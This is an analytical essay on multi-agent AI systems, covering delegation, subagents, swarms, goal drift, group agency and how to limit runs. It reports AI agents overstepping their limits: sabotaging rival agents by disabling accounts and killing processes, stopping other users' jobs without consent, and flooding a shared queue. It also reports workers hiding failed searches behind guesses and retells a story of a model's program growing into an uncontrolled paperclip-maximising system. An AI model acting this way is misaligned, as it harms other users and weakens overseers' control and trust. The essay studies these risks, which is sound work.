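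Simultaneous conflict, by contrast, requires at least two parties. In another test by Mohammadi and colleagues, several agents worked on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. An agent could read the order, pause to plan, and then act after another agent had already changed it. Without protection, this caused three conflicts per run with four agents and seven with eight. Atomix prevented all of them. A single agent doing the same jobs in sequence would see that the order was cancelled before trying to change its address. But it could still have the same conflict with a human colleague, so the cause is shared access rather than delegation.

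*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal AI agents, says that tools extend what an agent can do in the world, while subagents extend what it can think. The paper calls delegation "qualitatively different" from adding reasoning steps, because the orchestrator's context doesn't grow in proportion to the task. The claimed benefit is to memory and accuracy, and it doesn't give the workers any new power to act. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, subagents normally inherit their parent's tools and permissions. Ten such workers can do more at once than the parent, but only things the parent was already allowed to do.

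### Workers that outlast their reports

In ordinary fan-out, a worker ends after returning its report, and its subgoal ends too unless the orchestrator takes it up again. Some systems keep their workers longer. Under the rules in *MS-Eval*, the orchestrator should resume an existing subagent if it already has relevant context or if the new task continues its earlier work. *SemaClaw* gives each subagent a lasting identity document, which the orchestrator uses to decide where to send a job. Such a worker can retain a lot of information without pursuing a goal, because it may do nothing until the orchestrator calls it again.

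A long-lived worker has a lasting subgoal only if it continues a job after learning that the plan has changed. If it continues because nobody told it about the change, communication has failed.

### How instructions change in delegation

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to a request between the user and the worker. The questions asked for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrator without a search tool delegated to workers that had one. It had to delegate every item in one of these setups and could answer some from memory in the other. Workers ran on the same model as the orchestrator and started with empty contexts. The researchers tested four models on four sets of questions, each with one version about older facts and another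 about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

| Setup | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation did little harm to scores on older facts but lowered them by about ten points on recent ones. The effect varied widely between models. On recent economic growth figures, GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% with forced delegation. The small open model Qwen3 30B did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests. The search limits may have contributed to these results. For five books, a single agent could make ten searches and divide them freely among the books. An orchestrator could start up to ten workers, but each worker could make only two searches.

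Some orchestrators changed the user's question when they delegated it. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 delegated a search for the release year of a Lord Huron song with the same title. The worker returned 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. When GPT-5's instructions specified the type of a recent title, such as film or book, the type was correct only 6% of the time with forced delegation, compared with 93% for older books.

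Single agents also guess wrongly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for recent books, it sometimes added a guess about the kind of work, and the guess was wrong every time. But a single agent sees both its guess and the search results that contradict it, so it has a better chance of noticing the mistake. A worker sees only the altered question, and the orchestrator sees only the worker's final answer.

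Failed searches can go unreported in the same way. A worker that can't open a page may return a guess without mentioning the problem, and the orchestrator may then send another worker to the same page. When a website refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. When Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report such failures, accuracy improved only a little, so lost error messages explain only part of the gap.

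In one example from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, a program failed because one field name was missing from the orchestrator's instructions. The orchestrator had the information that documents would arrive in a field called "file_data", but it didn't pass the name on. The worker wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. The benchmark counts this as a hand-off loss, separate from cases where the orchestrator never had a necessary fact and cases where the worker had the fact but made a mistake anyway. Those other two kinds of failure could also happen to a single agent.

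A hand-off loss can also occur when a single agent clears its context and continues from its own notes. The loss comes from moving work between contexts, which fan-out does every time it starts a worker.

### Inheriting an old conclusion

An orchestrator that gives a worker its entire context leaves nothing out, but the worker then also reads conclusions that the orchestrator has since dropped. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured the effect with small Qwen3 models on tasks such as adding up transactions to find the largest category. Every worker received enough evidence to solve the task. One group received only that evidence, a second also received the orchestrator's correct conclusion, and a third received the evidence, the correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

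With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 19 points lower than it did with the evidence alone, and the 0.6-billion model scored about the same. The 4-billion and 8-billion models scored 15 and 13 points higher, because they used the correct conclusion and ignored the outdated one. Without the correct conclusion for comparison, though, the 8-billion model followed the outdated one 94% of the time.

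Thirty-two copies is an extreme number, but the harm also appeared in a more natural setup, where a parent wrote a first conclusion, received more evidence and corrected itself. In the cases where the parent did this, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 26 points when given 32 copies of the parent's first note. Passing on only the correct conclusion worked best, with an average score of 94.8% across the four models, compared with 73.7% for passing on everything and 71.5% for only the evidence. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew which conclusion was correct and a real orchestrator may not.

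The parent would have the same outdated text in its context if it carried on with the task itself, so delegation didn't create that text. Fan-out can even help, because a new worker doesn't have to be given the parent's whole context.

### Goals that survive a change of instructions

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, come closest to testing whether an agent keeps a goal after the reason for it has gone. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instruction from the developer, told them to maximise profit, while messages from others urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift by where the money went:

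drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total money

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right shares, 1 if all of it is in the wrong shares, and 0.2 if $80 of every $100 is in the right shares.

Working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no goal drift. Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A strong worker that continues a weaker one's job may therefore pick up its goal from the weaker one's actions, even when that goal conflicts with the written instruction.

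In another experiment, each model worked without delegating. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could think for longer. So even a single agent can keep pursuing a goal after its instruction has been replaced. However, the researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, and a model might be more likely to switch if told plainly.

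It is also hard to say when persistence is a fault. If a worker learns that its job is no longer needed but finishes its current file before stopping, the user might well approve. A worker that departs from its instructions may have drifted, or it may have adapted sensibly to new information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing between the two as an open challenge.

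### Tool calls and peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems* distinguishes two ways agents can work together. An agent can treat another as a tool call, sending it a prompt and getting back a response, and Anthropic finds that agents already do this efficiently. They do worse when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Most subagents in coding assistants work in the first way. They can run for an hour without asking permission, but so can a single agent whose user has approved its tools in advance.

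In the study's most interesting case of independent action, agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. In the coordinated version, 45 agents received the same prompt, a virtual machine each and access to a shared forum. They decided where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent judged which findings were new and valid. In the uncoordinated version, parallel agents searched places the researchers had assigned.

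| Version, with Claude Mythos Preview | Valid findings | Tokens | Tokens per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents that chose where to look | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Parallel agents with assigned places | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

By this measure the coordinated agents were three times as efficient, but roughly half of their findings came from outside the core directories, where the uncoordinated agents weren't allowed to search. When Anthropic counted only findings in the core directories, both groups used a similar number of tokens per finding. The gain may therefore come more from the freedom to search elsewhere than from the forum or the peer review. A single agent could also be given that freedom, and a fairer test of coordination would give it to the uncoordinated agents.

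The coordinated and uncoordinated agents shared only 12 findings. The coordinated agents found 254 flaws that the others missed, and the uncoordinated agents found nine that the coordinated agents missed despite using four times as many tokens. This is a good reason to run both when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future, but the experiment doesn't show how much specialisation contributed.

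Coordination was harder when agents depended on each other's information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the ones they all knew favoured the wrong option. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had also done badly on a task of this type, so the weakness affects both small and larger models, although Mythos 5 had largely overcome it.

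Running many copies of one model can also cause problems that no single copy would cause. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name. In another, agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing the same would probably have got its jobs through. The number of agents matters here, but it makes the system less able to reach its goals.

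### How a thousand agents divided a proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team with a clear hierarchy, in which one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The team received definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof, 47 smaller results from an earlier proof, and 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself.

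The researchers told the lead to split up the work and the helpers to expect assignments from it, but gave no other guidance on how to organise. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A helper that had proved something could ask to merge its branch into the main version, where a grader checked each of the 60 statements. This kept failed attempts in the helper's branch while making finished proofs available to every agent.

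The November run took 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first computer-checked proof, published in September 2026, took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. A researcher directed those agents, which used Prove2Me, a platform that tracked which statements depended on which. The November team used a third as many tokens, or about 2 million per agent, and its proof was a seventh as long. Better teamwork can't explain all of the saving, because the November team also had a stronger model and the 47 results from the first attempt.

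The helpers had some independence. No human assigned their tasks, and the researchers gave no guidance on the proof beyond the one-sentence sketch and the material supplied at the start. But an automatic safety classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and the helpers took their overall direction from the lead. Martin doesn't report how the helpers would have done if the lead had stopped sending messages, which would have shown how independent they were. The lead also received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

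Agents can also take less responsibility in a team than they do alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects, one of them a system for prioritising patients with possible sepsis, and on ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's job. Appointing one agent to look after safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents criticise each other's work did not reliably help. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that dividing the work itself makes a difference, and the gap was not consistently smaller with stronger models. It supports the agency view only in part, because the teams were less careful than single agents, which is not the same as being more agentic.

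### When workers serve different users

Subagents under one orchestrator normally serve a single request. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. As a commercial example, the paper cites the delivery company DoorDash, which already lets several people's agents add items to one group order.

In each of the study's 77 scenarios, across four settings, the researchers compared a team with one agent per user to a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests. The coordinator faced the same competing wishes, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of dividing the users among separate agents.

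In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget of tokens for running jobs overnight. In one scenario, they wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 completed 64% of the most valuable work that the budget allowed, while the team completed 30%, even though its members could message each other. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent can help the group while treating another user badly.

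Adding a team lead solved much of this problem. The researchers gave this agent no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With the lead, teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. Separate agents can therefore work well if one of them manages the shared budget, as an orchestrator does in ordinary fan-out.

In the second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. The Opus 5 team successfully handled 70% of those patients, and the coordinator handled 85%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was not the main reason for the failures. The team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what it heard from other callers.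 The coordinator's success rate was 84.3% without those instructions.

Timing mattered more in the third setting, where personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip and one user had a special request. The other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with Opus 5. Repeating them without changes saved 45.5% of the requests, while preventing an agent from ordering before it had read its messages saved 73.1%. In the fourth setting, where agents competed to get software fixes into a release, the coordinator again beat the team.

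The coordinator did better than the teams while using less compute, so extra compute doesn't explain these results. Running 74 of the scenarios once took the Opus 5 teams about 3.4 billion tokens, out of about 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together, so the coordinator used at most about 2 billion.

Conflict can become much worse when the users' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon began sabotaging one another, for instance by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

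An orchestrator could cause the same conflict by giving its own workers incompatible instructions. A single agent with all three instructions could detect the incompatibility immediately and ask the user which language to use.

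## Can a set of bounded workers add up to an agent?

Workers with small, short jobs can add up to an agent if something keeps a goal across those jobs, tracks their results and acts on them. An orchestrator usually does this, but a short program that calls a model in a loop can do it too. Each worker may stop after a few minutes while the run continues for days.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even extremely capable AI could consist of many services instead of one agent. A service performs a task for a client and delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation system may draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job ends when the text is translated. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can gain abilities without any part rewriting itself.

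Many researchers worry that an agent with almost any long-term goal would try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Drexler replies that neither would help with a task that is over in a minute, however intelligent the system is.

Drexler gives several reasons why combining such services need not produce a unified agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone with consistent preferences chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But even a system that does nothing, or acts only once, meets this consistency requirement, so meeting it does not show that a system has far-reaching goals.

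There is also no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. Suppose agent A gives plan X a utility of 10 and plan Y a utility of 0, while agent B gives X 0 and Y 3. X has the higher total, 10 to 3. Multiplying all of B's numbers by five changes none of B's choices, but Y then has the higher total, 15 to 10.

Services can also have opposed jobs, such as proposing a plan and criticising it. A service that is a fixed function from input to output cannot negotiate with another service or adapt to the other's purposes. A client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent.

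Drexler accepts that someone could deliberately build an agent out of services, and that agent-like behaviour could also emerge unintentionally from their interactions. He calls for more research on how to avoid this. He also sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

### How much of this survives in a fan-out

Ordinary fan-out keeps the small jobs of the services model but drops much of the separation between them.

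| Feature of the services model | In ordinary fan-out |
|---|---|
| Each part has a bounded task | Usually kept, since a worker does one assignment and reports |
| Time and resources are limited | Kept only if someone sets limits for the whole run |
| Parts keep no memory between tasks | Kept for short-lived workers, but not for the orchestrator or shared notes |
| Parts are diverse and may compete | Often dropped, since the workers may be copies of one model following one plan |
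| Parts lack skills outside their task | Dropped, since each worker runs on a general model |
| The client can consult any part | Often dropped, since the user deals mainly with the orchestrator |

Drexler expected developers to remove skills that a service didn't need, because they cost money. An efficient translation system therefore couldn't plan a car's route. But a language model that translates a page can also plan the route, so only its instructions and permissions limit it to translating.

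The argument about adding up utilities is also much weaker for workers under one orchestrator. They normally get their goals from a single request, so there are no rival preferences to combine.

Diversity matters most when some workers check others. Suppose each of three critics has a 70% chance of noticing that a report is false. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will notice 97% of the time. If they are identical copies that always miss the same things, the chance stays at 70%. Drexler similarly argues that deliberate deception is harder to coordinate among many different systems that cannot observe each other's actions. Subagents usually can't see each other's work, which helps, but they are often very similar.

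Limiting each worker doesn't limit the whole run. If each worker may run for only ten minutes, an orchestrator can still run 144 workers in a row over a day, each continuing from the previous one's notes. If every agent may start five others, down to a depth of three, one request can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 workers. With a limit of 100 steps each, they can take 15,500 steps in total.

### What makes a group an agent

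Philosophers have long studied whether human organisations can be agents. In the best-known account, Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for agency in 2011. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises these as having representational states (such as beliefs), motivational states (such as desires), and a capacity to process both and act on them. On this view, companies, churches and governments can be agents.

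A fan-out that repairs the online shop's discount codes could meet all three conditions. Its shared plan describes the fault, the owner's request gives it a goal, and its tools let it change the code. But a single agent with the same tools could also meet the conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that the workers contributed any agency.

Alternatively, the orchestrator may be the only agent, and the workers its instruments. Thomas Hobbes described human groups of this kind, in which the members authorise one person or body to speak and act for everyone. We can say everything we want to about such a group by describing what that person or body does. The case for a separate group agent is stronger when the group's view depends on how it combines its members' judgments.

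### Three consistent samples and an inconsistent vote

Combining judgments is harder than it looks. Suppose we sample a model three times, each time asking it to judge a proposed repair to the shop. Claim p is that the discount codes now work, and claim q is that ordinary prices are unchanged. The repair is ready to install only if both are true.

| | p: codes work | q: prices unchanged | p and q: ready to install |
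|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample B | Yes | No | No |
| Sample C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority vote is yes on p, yes on q and no on "p and q". That combination is contradictory and appears in no single sample.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalises it as the discursive dilemma and argues that any group with avowed purposes will run into it. To resolve it, the group has to impose "the discipline of reason" on its collective judgments, even if this overrides a majority. Pettit considers groups that do this to be subjects with intentions of their own.

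The dilemma is not rare. Suppose p and q are both true, and each sample judges each claim correctly 60% of the time, independently. Three samples produce the inconsistent result when one accepts both claims, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, which happens with probability 6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 12%.

With 101 samples, the probability rises to about 96%, because a majority almost always accepts p and almost always accepts q, but only about 36% of the samples accept both. So adding samples makes the vote more accurate on each claim but less coherent overall. For large votes, the problem disappears only when each sample is right on each claim more than about 71% of the time, because more than half of the samples then accept both.

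The dilemma arises when a system holds separate votes on connected questions and then acts on all the results. Most uses of majority voting avoid it because they put only one question to the vote, and best-of-n avoids it by returning one sample's whole answer.

An orchestrator that reads the three reports can resolve the conflict. It could accept the majority's view on p and q and conclude that the repair is ready, or it could keep the majority's verdict that the repair isn't ready and look for the claim that is wrong. The best option is probably to find out why sample B thinks prices have changed and run a test. The system would then have one consistent view, which might differ from every majority.

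Consistency doesn't require an orchestrator, though. One line of ordinary code could mark the repair as ready whenever both p and q pass. An orchestrator's advantage is that it can find connections nobody wrote into the code, such as a price change in one report that explains a failed payment in another. But it can also miss them, and in SwarmBench the orchestrators were worse at combining results than at dividing the work.

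Some philosophers object that treating a group as an agent hides what its members are doing. Suppose the group votes only on p and q and derives the conclusion from those votes. Sample C rejects p, so its answer is that the repair isn't ready, but the group will install it anyway. A person in C's place who was determined to prevent that could falsely vote against q as well. The majority would then reject q, and the group would not install the repair. The group's view would be consistent, but its rejection of q would result from that person's strategy and not from what the members believed.

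Ordinary subagents have little reason to do this because they serve the same request. Agents that work for different users may have a reason. In *Worse Together*, for example, agents competed to get their users' software fixes into a release.

### List on AI swarms

In October 2026, List discussed swarms with Matija Franklin, an agent safety researcher at Google DeepMind, in an interview published as *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). List gave the conditions for agency in slightly different words: a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public square can have emergent properties, but only a suitably organised collective can meet these conditions.

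List thinks group agents were arguably the first artificial agents, with the Roman Catholic Church among the oldest surviving examples. Society has therefore had a long time to work out how to treat agents that are not biological organisms. List had already argued in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that organisations and AI systems raise similar moral and regulatory problems, because both can be goal-directed agents that affect the social world.

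One of those problems is the responsibility gap, where a system causes harm but nobody can trace it to a particular person's actions. The law can hold a company itself liable and make it pay compensation. How to sanction an AI system is less clear, since it may have no assets to take. List calls company law a template for AI, but doesn't claim that it carries over directly. Treating ordinary fan-out as a separate legal person seems to fit the template poorly, because the user or company that runs it already has assets and can be held liable.

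Franklin asked whether recent swarms show early signs of group agency or are still collections of individual agents. List called the events scary for society and fascinating to study, and brought up research on how groups pool judgments. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller of the University of Maryland combined students' multiple-choice exams into an imaginary student who gave the most common answer to each question. This student scored much higher than the real students' average.

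The imaginary student is an example of collective performance without collective agency. It has high marks, but no goals and no way to act on anything. The same is true of a majority vote over samples, so a swarm's high scores are not evidence of group agency unless the swarm also meets List's three conditions.

### When the answer is a program

A story from an online forum for AI safety researchers describes how an agent could arise from a model that isn't one. A developer builds a powerful model that only predicts text, then asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. The model's first answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for something more creative, it outputs a short program that would call the model for ideas, have it turn each idea into code, and run that code.

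The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. The story then imagines what might have happened if the program had run. It could have crashed or placed a lot of pointless orders. In the worst case, one of the calls detects poor coordination among the others and writes code to improve it. Later programs keep a shared database, recover from errors and shut down competing branches. Eventually they form a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips, even though the model at its centre is no smarter than before and never wanted anything.

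The story's moral is that the danger comes from strong optimisation, meaning a powerful search for answers that score well. Agents are only one thing such a search can find. On this view, banning agents would not be enough, because a sufficiently good adviser could recommend another dangerous plan and people might carry it out.

One reader objected that the story presents an intuition as an argument. The same reader thought that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent under any reasonable definitions, and that the idea seemed to work only because it was so abstract. Another reader recalled an experiment in which ChatGPT, while pretending to be a computer with internet access, worked out that ChatGPT's web address would lead to a language model like itself. The experiment makes it more plausible that a model could infer, as the story requires, that a program could call a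 model like itself.

The objection about definitions is partly right. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for example, consistently picking actions that serve a goal is part of goal-directedness. But agency and optimisation are partly separable. AlphaGo searches very well but rates low on most of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions of agency.

The story also shows that optimisation is not sufficient. The program is only text on a screen and causes no harm until someone runs it or acts on the model's advice. A loop without a capable model isn't sufficient either. If a plan needs 100 calls in a row to work and each works 99% of the time, the plan succeeds only 37% of the time. Qwen3-Coder's recursive calls went wrong in a similar way.

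Present-day fan-out removes the step where the developer reads the program. When a model in Claude Code asks for a subagent, the software normally starts it without anyone first checking the instructions. Branwen argues that people want tasks done rather than advice, which suggests that users will often accept this. The agent in the story is also made of bounded parts, since each call ends after writing some text. The loop provides the lasting goal, the database provides the memory, and the code acts on the world.

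### Can stronger optimisation make a system safer?

Drexler argues that it can, because optimising a system for one task limits what else it does. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. The argument applies when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises both resource use and side effects.

The paperclip request meets only one of these conditions. It has a time limit, since the developer wants the paperclips by the next day, but it doesn't limit how many to get or count resources and side effects as costs. The table compares three imaginary plans under different objectives. In the last two columns, the user values the first 1,000 paperclips at $20 and any more at nothing.

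| Plan | Most paperclips | $20 minus costs | Also charging 1 cent per unwanted email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 for $12 | 1,000 | $8 | $8 |
| Spend $1 on emailing 5,000 strangers, who send 3,000 | 3,000 | $19 | −$31 |
| Spend $5,000 on a swarm that gets a million | 1,000,000 | −$4,980 | −$4,980 |

A stronger optimiser is more likely to find the best plan in each column, which is the swarm under the first objective and the ordinary purchase under the last. The middle column shows how the approach can fail. Its objective limits the quantity and counts the money spent but ignores the nuisance to strangers, so the best plan is to send 5,000 unwanted emails.

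So the effect of strong optimisation depends on the objective. A user who gives an orchestrator a budget and a deadline has met part of Drexler's condition, but listing every side effect that matters is much harder. Describing a limited objective in a prompt also differs from building a system to optimise it, because a general model may misread the prompt or ignore part of it.

### Judging the waters as well as the boats

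*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in Noema magazine, locates the problem in the setting that agents share. In its example, a hundred fishing boats set out and hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep going and bring home a catch. If nothing changes, those ten profit from ignoring the warning, and fewer captains may turn back next time.

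Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for groups of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. A group of well-behaved agents can still behave badly, and most settings will include some badly behaved agents anyway. People have laws and reputations to restrain them, while agents mostly don't. Bariach and Law still consider training safe models essential, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

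A rule can change the outcome without changing any of the captains. Suppose the catch is worth $1,000 and a patrol stops one in four boats that ignore a warning. A fine of more than $4,000 would make ignoring the warning unprofitable on average. The equivalent for AI agents might be a limit on how often each one can use a shared service, which could have prevented the flood of requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

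The fishing story fits agents with different owners better than it fits fan-out. Subagents under one orchestrator are like boats in a single fleet, whose owner can order them back. But they may still operate alongside other owners' agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes between them. Asking whether a single model behaves well is therefore a question of "the wrong size" for agents that bargain with each other. People will need to know whether someone has the authority to put things right when the combined result harms them.

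### What to limit

On the compute view, the obvious limit is on the total tokens, money or time a run may use. The philosopher Toby Ord describes swarms as "a new form of inference-scaling" in an analysis reported in *Import AI 475*, an AI research newsletter (Clark, 2026). In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents had only about the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

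If that rate held up to 10,000 agents, a swarm of that size would match a single agent given 81 to 625 times the tokens each member uses. Coordination would waste much of the swarm's compute, but the swarm could still do much more by a deadline than one agent could. Ord had hoped for a bigger loss, because swarms that scale this well could make runaway self-improvement by AI more likely. Treating a swarm as extra compute therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

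A limit on compute does little to prevent damaging actions that need few tokens. Deleting a shop's customer database may take a command of fewer than twenty tokens, so even a tight budget would allow it. On the agency view, a designer would limit what workers may do and for how long, for example by giving them read-only access to the database that expires. Drexler's approach leads to much the same limits, but also gives workers separate, narrow jobs. Limits on actions would not, however, prevent a system without tools from writing a dangerous plan that a person then follows.

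*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes limiting the number of agents and outlawing large swarms. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at once. His concern about supervision is reasonable, but the number of agents is a poor guide to the danger. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in isolated machines, and a grader checked their statements, whereas just three agents rewriting the same program in different languages came into conflict.

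A cap on the number of agents would also be inadequate if it counted only those running at one time. An orchestrator could keep fewer than ten workers running and still start thousands over a week, so any limit on time or permissions has to cover the whole run, including every replacement worker.
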